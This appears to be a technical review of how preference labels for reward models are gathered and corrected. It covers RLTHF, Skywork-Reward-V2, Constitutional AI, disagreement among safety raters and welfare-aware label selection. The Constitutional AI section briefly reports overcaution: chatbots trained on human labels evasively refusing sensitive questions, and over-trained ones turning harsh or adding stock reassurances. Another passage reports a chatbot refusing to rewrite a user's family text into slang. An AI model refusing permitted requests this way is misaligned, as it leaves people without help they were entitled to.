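A confidence threshold sends a pair to a person when the judge seems unsure about it. Another way to find machine errors is to check whether each label fits the pattern of the others. *RLTHF*, short for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback" (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), trains a reward model on an LLM's labels and has people check the labels that the reward model contradicts. It then retrains the reward model on the corrections, so one human label can also fix mistakes on similar pairs.

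### Finding the suspect labels

The method works in rounds:

1. An LLM such as GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and of what makes a good response.
2. The researchers train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair they calculate how far the reward model supports the label, r(chosen) − r(rejected), and rank the pairs from most to least support.
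4. They flip the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people check the next most contradicted ones.
5. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the better-supported machine labels, then return to step 3.

A reward model can contradict labels in its own training data because it learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If GPT-4o nearly always favours summaries that include the main point but once picks one that omits it, the reward model still tends to score the summary with the main point higher.

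Xu and colleagues divide the ranking at two points where support changes sharply. GPT-4o's labels are mostly right above the first point, the "elbow", and many are wrong below the second, the "knee". Between these points, the researchers expect the labels to be just over 50% accurate and consider human labeling not worthwhile.

The elbow also determines which labels to flip. If support at the elbow is +4, the researchers flip every label with support below −4, because they reason that such a pair has strong features favoring the other response. People start checking labels at −4.

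Two settings control the next training set. The back-off ratio determines how far above the knee the researchers stop accepting machine labels. A high ratio gives cleaner data but covers fewer kinds of pairs, so they start at 60% and reduce it to 10% in later rounds. The amplification ratio, normally four, is the number of copies of each human label in the training set. Without the extra copies, a few thousand corrections would have little influence among tens of thousands of machine labels.

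RLTHF runs all these steps on a random quarter of the dataset, then uses the final reward model to label the full dataset, including that quarter. In each round, people check 4% of the sample, or 1% of the full dataset. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, has 161,000 training pairs, so six rounds require about 9,700 human labels. This is 6% of the full dataset and 24% of the sample.

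### What the human labels added

On HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o alone to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the pairs. On the TL;DR summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people labelled 7%. Starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini made almost no difference once people had labelled 10% of the pairs.

The next table shows accuracy after five rounds with parts of the method removed. GPT-4o mini produced the first labels in these tests.

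| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model, before any corrections | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The reward model barely improved without human labels, so it could not correct GPT-4o mini's mistakes by retraining on its own selections. Human labels alone also added almost nothing.

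This complicates the comparison with random selection. Xu and colleagues report that each human label in RLTHF raised accuracy 15.9 times as much on HH-RLHF as a label on a randomly chosen pair, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. The random baseline kept GPT-4o's labels on all the other pairs, so it had no back-off, and they don't mention using amplification. The reported ratio implies that random labels raised accuracy by about 0.9 points on HH-RLHF. Targeted labels without amplification or back-off raised it by 0.8 points in the table above. Much of RLTHF's advantage may therefore come from how it uses human labels rather than how it chooses pairs for people to label. Testing random selection with amplification and back-off would separate the two effects.

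### How the "human" labels were made

RLTHF collected no new human labels for its experiments. When the method called for a human label, the researchers looked it up in a modified version of the existing dataset. To make this version, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it contradicted, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They treated the modified labels as the ground truth for all experiments.

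After this step, every label favors the response that one reward model scores higher, so the "human" checks in RLTHF return that model's labels. The test accuracies apparently measure agreement with the same kind of label. Reward models trained on RLTHF's final labels reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF. That would be hard to achieve against the original votes, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

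Xu and colleagues made the change because they thought it unfair to penalize RLTHF for mistakes in the human labels, which would be mixed up with the hard pairs it selects. A developer who hires real raters would face this problem. If a rater sided with the minority on a contested pair, RLTHF would copy that vote four times into the training set. The experiments show that a small share of consistent labels is enough to reproduce a consistent standard, but accuracy with real raters could be considerably lower.

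The researchers also trained language models on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before this training. The table shows how often it judged the trained model's response better.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
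| GPT-4o plus random "human" labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF's lead over the all-"human" data is 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, each lead is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The judge was also a language model, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer RLTHF's responses.

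### Are contradicted labels mistakes?

The flipping step comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their support for each human label. About a quarter of the labels had negative average support. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the most support, 54.4% of pairs with support near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the least support.

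They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the least support did worse than guessing on validation pairs, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the two least-supported tenths made that data useful for training.

However, when Wang and colleagues trained on the whole dataset, models trained without flipping labels did better on the original human validation labels. Models trained with flipping gave steadier results on GPT-4's labels and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the human label. Wang and colleagues interpret the unflipped models' advantage on the human labels as overfitting to noise. It could also mean that some labels recorded real preferences before they were flipped, even though they differed from GPT-4's labels.

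Ordinary disagreement could even account for the number of flips. Suppose a share p of people take the majority side on every pair. Two random people then agree

p² + (1 − p)²

of the time, which equals the reported 63% when p is 75.5%. A reward model that always chose the majority's favourite would contradict 24.5% of individual labels, almost exactly the share that Xu and colleagues flipped, even if no rater had made a mistake. Real pairs vary in how far they divide people, so this doesn't prove that the flipped labels were sound. It does show that a contradicted label is weak evidence of an error when each pair has only one vote.

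A milder correction is to lower the weight of a suspect label instead of reversing it. Wang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces a 100–0 label with shares such as 90–10. This uses the same loss as training on vote shares, except that the developer chooses the shares. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is reversed, using features such as the gap between the two responses' scores. If the estimates were accurate, a 60–40 pair could keep something close to its real shares, but a single vote per pair gives little information for checking the estimates.

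### Where the contested pairs go

RLTHF ranks pairs by how well GPT-4o's label fits its other labels, which is a poor guide to whether people disagree. If raters are divided between long and short answers and GPT-4o always picks the long one, the reward model will learn this pattern and agree strongly with those labels. The pairs then rank above the elbow, and RLTHF accepts their labels without human review. A mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently would go undetected in the same way. As a safeguard, people check a sample from the top of the ranking, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and can catch only a large mismatch.

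Other contested pairs probably fall in the middle, where nobody reviews them and back-off removes many from the reward model's training. The middle also contains pairs where people have no preference. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses just ask what kind the user wants. Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that small score gaps are a better sign of such ties than of strong disagreement.

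*Targeting Misalignment* instead sends people the cases where the reward model and the language model being trained conflict most, treating these conflicts as a sign that both models lack the relevant knowledge. This could expose some errors that a reward model trained on one LLM's labels would repeat. But the method is still designed to find gaps in the models' knowledge rather than cases where people disagree.

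Xu and colleagues attribute RLTHF's lead over the all-"human" data to back-off, which they say removed noisy and biased pairs. Some of these pairs may have been contested, but the language model still trained on every pair because the final reward model labelled the full dataset. Leaving out contested pairs could therefore have helped only indirectly, by making the reward model more consistent, and the flipping step had already made the "human" labels consistent. To test whether leaving them out explains the lead, the researchers would need to apply the same back-off to the fully labelled data.

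### What a reward model loses without them

Other papers also give evidence that ambiguous pairs contribute little to accuracy. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained reward models on separate groups of pairs and found that models learned faster and generalised better from pairs with robust preferences than from ambiguous ones. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in a simulation that reward models got worse as label corruption increased, and takes this as support for filtering. But every pair in that simulation has a true answer, so ambiguity can only be noise. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that an independent reward model contradicted a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories of the public datasets it examined, and it also supports filtering.

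Filtering also changes what the remaining labels say about people. Suppose 60% of the population prefers the short response on a certain kind of pair, and three people vote on each. They will all choose the short one 21.6% of the time and all choose the long one 6.4% of the time. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs will therefore see the short response win

0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064) = 77%

of the time. The best score gap triples, from 0.41 to 1.22. Removing pairs that a reward model contradicts can go further. If the reward model favours the short response on all these pairs, filtering leaves only votes for it and flipping turns the rest into votes for it. Either way, a 60–40 division becomes 100–0 in the training data.

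Standard tests rarely reveal this problem because their creators often remove contested pairs too. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers several media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on a winner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they favoured the same response 68% of the time. Since "slightly better" choices were less consistent, it tested models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". This makes the test more reliable for clear preferences, but it does not lower the score of a reward model that is badly overconfident on close pairs.

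### Skywork-Reward-V2: a small human set and millions of machine labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human corrections on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs, and many of the existing labels were unreliable.

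In the first stage, people checked a "gold" set of labels while several LLMs produced a larger "silver" set. Before anyone judged a pair, an LLM wrote notes on the task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what the user probably wanted, and how to judge that pair. People checked and edited these notes for the gold set.

The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, they used the probability p that the reward model gave the human choice to decide how many similar unlabelled pairs to collect:

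number of pairs = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.

For each gold pair the model got wrong, the researchers retrieved eight similar pairs. They retrieved three for a gold pair with p = 0.7 and one for a gold pair with p = 0.95. LLMs then labelled the new pairs, using the most similar gold pairs as examples in the prompt. Human labels therefore exposed weaknesses in the reward model and also showed the LLMs how to judge similar pairs. The researchers repeated the cycle eight times, covering about a million pairs.

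Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. They produced roughly 100,000 labels in total, or 0.4% of the final dataset, and each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

The second stage used no people. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone and kept an existing label if this model agreed with it and either the first-stage model or the LLMs did too. They later flipped the labels on pairs from the 14 million they had discarded and added these pairs to the training data for an experimental version. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of the labels that the models had flipped. With two older Skywork models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

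### What people did that models did not

In a single-round test, filtering the data with LLMs alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Including similar gold examples in the LLMs' prompts added 0.9 points. Over all eight rounds, the human-guided process with flipped labels reached 83.0 on an early version of the data. The same reward-model and LLM filtering without human guidance reached 74.5.

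In a further experiment, the researchers identified which part of the human work mattered by giving annotators three levels of support and training a reward model on each set of labels.

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the LLM's notes | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, LLMs and the full instructions | 74.2 |

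People who only read both responses and picked one, as in most preference datasets, added just 0.4 points. The full procedure, which required annotators to look up factual claims and have an LLM run code but left the final decision to them, added 3.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from careful checking rather than people's tastes.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often other ways of labelling reproduced the gold labels. LLMs alone matched 75% of objective labels and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People without LLM tools matched 81% and 76%. This comparison favours methods that resemble the one used to make the gold set, so a mismatch doesn't prove that people without tools were wrong. On subjective pairs, they may have had different preferences from the first annotators.

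### Benchmarks with few contested pairs

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model outscored every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks. The table compares it with the best of those earlier models, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, and with the combined judgments of the LLMs used for labelling.

| Benchmark | What decides the right answer | INF-ORM | Skywork-V2 | LLM panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
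| RewardBench | Semi-automatic labels, checked by hand | 95.1 | 96.4 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | Tests of facts, instructions, mathematics, safety and more | 76.5 | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| PPE-Preference | A user's vote on Chatbot Arena | 64.2 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| PPE-Correctness | A known correct answer | 64.4 | 83.4 | 89.6 |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings, checked by people | 70.5 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors added on purpose | 75.4 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
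| JudgeBench | A known correct answer | 70.2 | 80.0 | 87.8 |
| Average | | 73.8 | 85.8 | 86.0 |

The version with flipped pairs averaged 88.6. Most of these benchmarks use comparisons in which one response is clearly better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026) uses new prompts written by people, but it mainly tests skills such as factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues say the pairs they read in several test sets had a strong preference signal, but they did not measure this.

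PPE-Preference is the benchmark most likely to contain many contested pairs, because it uses ordinary users' votes. It has only one vote per pair, so we can't identify the contested ones. If people split 80–20 on every pair, a model that always chose the majority's favourite would score 80%. The version with flipped pairs scores 79.8%, and we can't tell from the benchmark how many of its misses are machine errors rather than minority votes.

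Annotators also gave priority to objective pairs with little controversy and discarded any pair they could not decide on. About three-quarters of the pairs labelled in the first stage counted as objective, and only 6% as highly controversial. Liu and colleagues say that mixing opposite preferences in early experiments led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. They acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences and that a single reward model may not capture the range of human views.

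The gold set also reflects the small group that made it, and benchmark rankings may not show this. Jha found that the two expert raters in MultiPref disagreed on half of the pairs. Crowdworkers and experts also often favoured different responses on individual pairs, yet their labels put six language models in the same order. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the order 86% of the time.

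## Constitutional AI: machine labels for harmlessness, human labels for helpfulness

RLTHF and Skywork-Reward-V2 choose individual pairs for people to check. An earlier method, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), divided the work by subject. Researchers at Anthropic trained a reward model on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness made by a language model. They used no human labels for harmlessness. They guided the language model with a short list of written principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

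Routing by subject needs no confidence threshold, because nobody estimates whether a pair is hard or contested. People label the helpfulness pairs, even those on which nearly everyone would agree, and the model labels the harmlessness pairs, even those on which people would disagree.

### From a principle to a soft label

Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and a language model wrote another 140,335. The researchers had a helpful chatbot answer these prompts, criticise its own answers and rewrite them. They fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, then used it to produce two new responses to every prompt.

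Another language model, the feedback model, compared the two responses. It received the conversation, the responses marked A and B, and one of 16 principles, drawn at random for each pair. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Another was to choose the less harmful response but avoid preachy ones. Drawing from all 16 made the reward model more robust than using the same principle every time.

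The label came from the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two letters:

label for A = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B")).

If the model gives "A" a 45% chance and "B" 15%, with the rest going to other words, the soft label is 75% for A. The reward model trains on this number as if it were a vote share, so the best score gap for the pair is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10.

Bai and colleagues report that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, though they judged this by the quality of the responses and give no figures. They suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. They checked calibration on comparisons they had written and ranked themselves, so a 75% label means the model would match the researchers' ranking about three times in four, not that 25% of people would prefer the other response.

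### Clamping the labels after reasoning

The feedback model picked the better response more often when it reasoned step by step first. But it usually stated its choice in that reasoning, so the probability it then assigned to each response was close to 0 or 100%. Reward models trained on these labels led the chatbot to give more extreme responses.

The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. A range of 20–80% improved the results slightly, and 40–60% improved them further. The table shows how clamping changes the best score gap.

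| Probability after reasoning | Best gap, no clamping | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Clamping probably helps because a response can no longer get a much higher score by condemning a request more forcefully. But it also discards information. A 99% verdict and a 70% verdict both become 60%, which looks like a 6-to-4 vote among people. A small score gap in this reward model therefore doesn't show that people disagree.

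The researchers could instead have sampled several chains of reasoning for each pair and averaged the results. Averaging five samples slightly improved accuracy when they tested how well models pick the better response, but doing the same for labelling would have meant running the feedback model five times per pair.

### The comparison with human feedback

Crowdworkers compared the finished chatbots by talking to two at a time and choosing the better response to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the chatbots trained on machine harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels for both qualities. The chatbots trained on machine labels also almost never avoided a sensitive question, whereas the human-trained ones often gave replies such as "I can't answer that".

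The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of replacing people with a model, because the standard for judging responses also changed. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked workers to choose the more harmless response, and they often chose evasive ones. In the final comparison, it told workers to prefer the less evasive response if both were equally harmless, so they judged the human-trained chatbot by a standard it hadn't been trained on. That chatbot also started from a different model, one that hadn't been fine-tuned on rewritten answers. A fairer test would have had people label the same pairs under the new instructions.

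Too much training on the machine labels made the chatbot harsh towards users or led it to add stock reassurances, such as telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### What laboratories disclose now

Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the latest version to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. If a model does the ranking, as in 2022, the rankings are machine-made preference labels.

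However, Anthropic's practice no longer matches the strict division of 2022, because people also evaluate safety. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, lists three jobs for crowd workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. An undated Anthropic policy page describes human reviewers who evaluate responses for safety, quality, helpfulness and accuracy.

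The share of each kind of label that models now make is not public. The law firm Goodwin (2026) examined the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published under California's law on training data. Both companies listed broad categories, including data from human evaluators and synthetic data, but no specific datasets.

### The case for machine labels

Rater agreement on MultiPref offers some support for automating harmlessness labels first. The same raters agreed far more often about which response was less harmful than about which was better overall, although many of those pairs may have involved no harm.

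A model can also apply one standard to every pair, while crowdworkers disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. Different models agree well when the question is narrow. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two open-weight models judged 140 responses to requests about subjects such as elections, corruption and surveillance. In 94.9% of cases, they agreed on whether the response complied with the request. Their harmfulness scores matched exactly only 63% of the time, though they were almost always within one point of each other.

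Automating harmlessness labels also spares people some unpleasant work, because labellers have to read text that somebody tried to make harmful. But in 2022 people still wrote almost a quarter of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and Anthropic's crowd workers continue to do adversarial testing.

The strongest argument for labelling from a written standard is that people can read and criticise it. Nobody can read tens of thousands of preference labels and state what they reward as a whole. The earlier human labels rewarded evasion, and removing that preference would have required new labels. With written principles, the researchers could make a change by editing a sentence. Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) in full, and anyone may reuse it without permission.

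### Safety ratings differ between people

A single standard is a drawback if people legitimately disagree about harm. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 careless raters, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating.

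A safety expert also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts belonged to the team that writes the rating guidelines, so the gap may show how far a company's rules differ from ordinary opinion. A model that followed those rules perfectly would disagree with most raters on many of these conversations. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday use.

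Some of the disagreement among raters may be noise. If a rater answered "yes" by mistake on 2% of the questions, independently each time, they would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere differences from errors. Agreement within racial groups also depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with each other most on one measure, and White raters did on two others.

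In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

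These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than differences in the scores. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating a response above some level of toxicity, an 18% reduction in the odds would give a man a 45% chance. The researchers also found that raters disagreed on 85.3% of the responses, but they counted any difference in ratings as disagreement, even between a 4 and a 5.

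They then trained models on the ratings. Keeping every toxicity rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. This result fits the argument for preserving disagreement, but keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels, which could explain part of the gain.

Studies of generated images support the same conclusion. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), women gave images an average harm score of 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, and men gave 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. The wording of the question also affects ratings. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked people how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it would be to others, and the gap between the two answers was larger among White raters than among other raters. A principle that tells a model to choose the "less harmful" response doesn't specify whether that means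 less harmful to the person judging it or to others.

However, a rater's background predicts little about any one rating. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline prompts. Ten demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Features of the prompt, such as a risk to children, explained 27.3%.

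GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings of new prompts more accurately after seeing 100 of that person's earlier ratings than after seeing the group's average ratings. Its average error was 20 points with the person's own ratings and 25 points with the group's averages. People therefore have lasting views about harm that can be only partly predicted from their age, sex and politics.

### Applying a rule and choosing one

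In much of the dispute over machine labels, people confuse whether a response breaks a stated rule with whether the rule is right. People who disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss self-harm, for example, can still agree that a particular response discussed it.

An AI model can often label whether a response breaks a rule, provided that people applying the same rule confirm a sample of its labels. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested this with 90 responses, each paired with a description of a violation. Six people and an LLM judge decided whether each response fit its description. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.71. The people agreed with one another about as well as the judge agreed with them.

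Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, matters here because most responses may break no rule. If two judges each passed 90% of responses at random, they would agree 82% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can overstate consistency for this reason. It reports less agreement on safety and cultural sensitivity than on clearer criteria, and concludes that LLM judges are better suited to obvious signals than to questions that depend on context.

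AI judges also disagree when the rules are vague or conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. Three leading models then judged whether each of 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary requests, since the researchers sought difficult ones.

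They attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the rules. In one case, a chatbot refused a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the rules allow a chatbot to push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled it a violation because the rules let users have their own text transformed. The document supports both readings, so another machine label cannot settle the disagreement. Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority and write that down.

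The choice of judge can also change the standard that responses are held to. *SpecEval* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge of compliance with companies' written rules and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Each also scored its own responses slightly higher under its own company's rules. When the rules don't say how to refuse, the labels can reflect the judge's own preference for certain kinds of refusal. A developer could compare several judges and use their disagreements to find rules that need clarifying.

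Improving the judge cannot show that the rule is right. If a rule requires a chatbot to refuse a certain kind of request and 60% of people prefer the refusal, even a judge that applies the rule perfectly will contradict the other 40%. To do better for them, the developer would have to change the rule or let it vary between users.

For now, the companies that train the models decide the rules. Ali and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI for fixing norms in advance and so bypassing human disagreement. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. People's votes would be more useful on principles than on individual pairs, because one decision about a principle can determine thousands of labels.

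## Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition: choosing whose preferences to ask about

If people want different things from a chatbot, a developer can train it to adapt to each user instead of giving everyone the same response. The training data then need a label for every combination of a person and a pair of responses, which costs far more than one label per pair. A language model can predict many of these labels from a description of each person, but its predictions will be more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a way to decide which people to ask, and about what.

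It has four steps:

1. The language model that the developer wants to train reads a person's profile and predicts the probability p that this person prefers response A to response B.
2. Several stronger models, the references, make the same prediction. Their average is μ.
3. WAPA uses p and μ to estimate how much each human label would help, picks the most valuable one, updates its estimates and repeats until the budget runs out.
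4. The developer trains the model on the human labels it bought and on p for all other comparisons.

RLTHF also looks for labels that are probably wrong, but it doesn't consider whose preferences they describe.

### Finding confident mistakes

If the person prefers A, the squared error of the prediction is (1 − p)². If they prefer B, it is p². Nobody knows the answer yet, so WAPA uses μ as the probability of A and calculates the expected error:

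score = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

A human label removes this error, so a high score means the label is worth buying. The table compares three items, with entropy in bits.

| Item | AI's prediction p | References' average μ | Entropy of p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| The references dispute a confident prediction | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| The references support a confident prediction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

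A developer who routes by entropy would send the unsure item to a person and couldn't tell the other two apart. WAPA would choose the item where the prediction is confident but the references contradict it. Measuring how much the references differ from one another could also miss that item, because all three might predict 0.2.

The score is the sum of two parts:

score = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The squared gap between p and μ measures how far the AI is from the references, and μ(1 − μ) measures how unsure the references are on average. For the disputed item, these are 0.49 and 0.16. In the experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the gap. Using the gap alone changed the average result by at most 0.07 points on a 100-point scale, while using only the references' uncertainty lowered it by 2.3 to 2.7 points.

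### How much one person's gain counts

A developer who only maximises average accuracy can leave some people with poor labels, much as the average guarantee in Trust or Escalate can hide a failing subgroup. Ding and colleagues therefore give each person i a utility Uᵢ, which is 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. Human labels count as having no error. They combine the utilities into

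welfare = Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ,

with a logarithm in place of the power when ρ = 0. The weight wᵢ states how much person i matters to the application, and ε is a small constant, 0.5 in the main experiments. If each person has M comparisons, one more label raises welfare by about

(score / M) × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1).

The developer can name a target group and give its members γ times the weight of everyone else. A tutoring service might do this for students who want guiding questions instead of quick answers. The exponent ρ controls aversion to inequality. At ρ = 1 the last factor is 1, so equal improvements count equally. Lower values of ρ give more weight to improvements for people whose labels are currently poor.

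Suppose one person has a utility of 0.7 and another has 0.9. With ρ = −5, the same improvement counts (1.4/1.2)⁶ ≈ 2.5 times as much for the first person as for the second. If the second person belongs to a target group with γ = 2, the first person's improvement still counts slightly more. With an extremely negative ρ, the group weights stop mattering and WAPA raises the lowest utility as far as it can.

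Ding and colleagues prove that choosing the best label at each step gives the highest estimated welfare possible for the budget. This works because each further label for the same person adds no more than the one before. The proof covers only estimated welfare, so it guarantees nothing about actual welfare if the references don't match what people want.

### What a fifth of the labels bought

The main tests used Roleplay, a dataset of invented people and their preferences from *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025). Its four main collections represent Africa, Asia, North America and Europe, each with 67 to 77 people and more than 600 comparisons per person. The AI was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the references were Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Requesting a human label meant looking up the dataset's label, and the budget covered 20% of comparisons.

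The table gives utility on a 100-point scale, averaged over the four collections, with equal weights and ρ = 1. The worst-served tenth are the people with the lowest utilities under each method. APL prioritises pairs whose responses differ greatly according to a preliminary trained model. BAL-PM combines disagreement among the references with variety in the prompts.

| How the method chooses labels to buy | Average | Worst-served tenth |
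|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| APL | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Random | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Entropy of the AI's prediction | 86.5 | 82.2 |
| BAL-PM | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Disagreement among the references | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| WAPA | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Best possible choice, knowing every label | 96.6 | 94.3 |

Selecting by entropy helped the worst-served tenth barely more than random selection did, because the model can be confidently wrong about these people and entropy skips confident predictions. WAPA raised this group's utility by almost 10 points without extra inequality aversion, because its score is high where the references indicate that the model is wrong.

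Lowering ρ to −5 added only 0.1 to 0.3 points for the worst-served tenth, probably because the invented people started out with similar utilities. In the African collection, the worst-served tenth began at 77 and the average was 82, so ρ = −5 made their gains count only about 25% more.

The group weight had a much larger effect. Doubling it for a randomly chosen tenth of people, with ρ = 1, gave that group over a third of the budget and raised its utility by 9 to 10 points. Everyone else got fewer labels. Combining γ = 2 with ρ = −5 kept about 4 points of the group's gain and lowered the overall average by at most 0.2 points.

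### After training

Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the mixed labels with DPO and tested how well it predicted preferences on new comparisons. With γ = 2 and ρ = −5, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average utility between a model trained only on AI labels and one trained only on the dataset's true labels. BAL-PM closed 50% to 59% of the gap, and entropy closed 40% to 49%. The results held for people whose labels had not been available for training.

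These are percentages of a small gap, 1.4 to 1.9 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from another family, the gap was more than 6 points and WAPA recovered only 28% to 33% of it. The next table shows both models on new comparisons for the African collection's training group.

| Training labels | Qwen utility | Qwen accuracy | Llama utility | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 83.4 | 75.2% | 80.0 | 69.1% |
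| 20% true, chosen at random | 84.1 | 76.2% | 81.5 | 72.2% |
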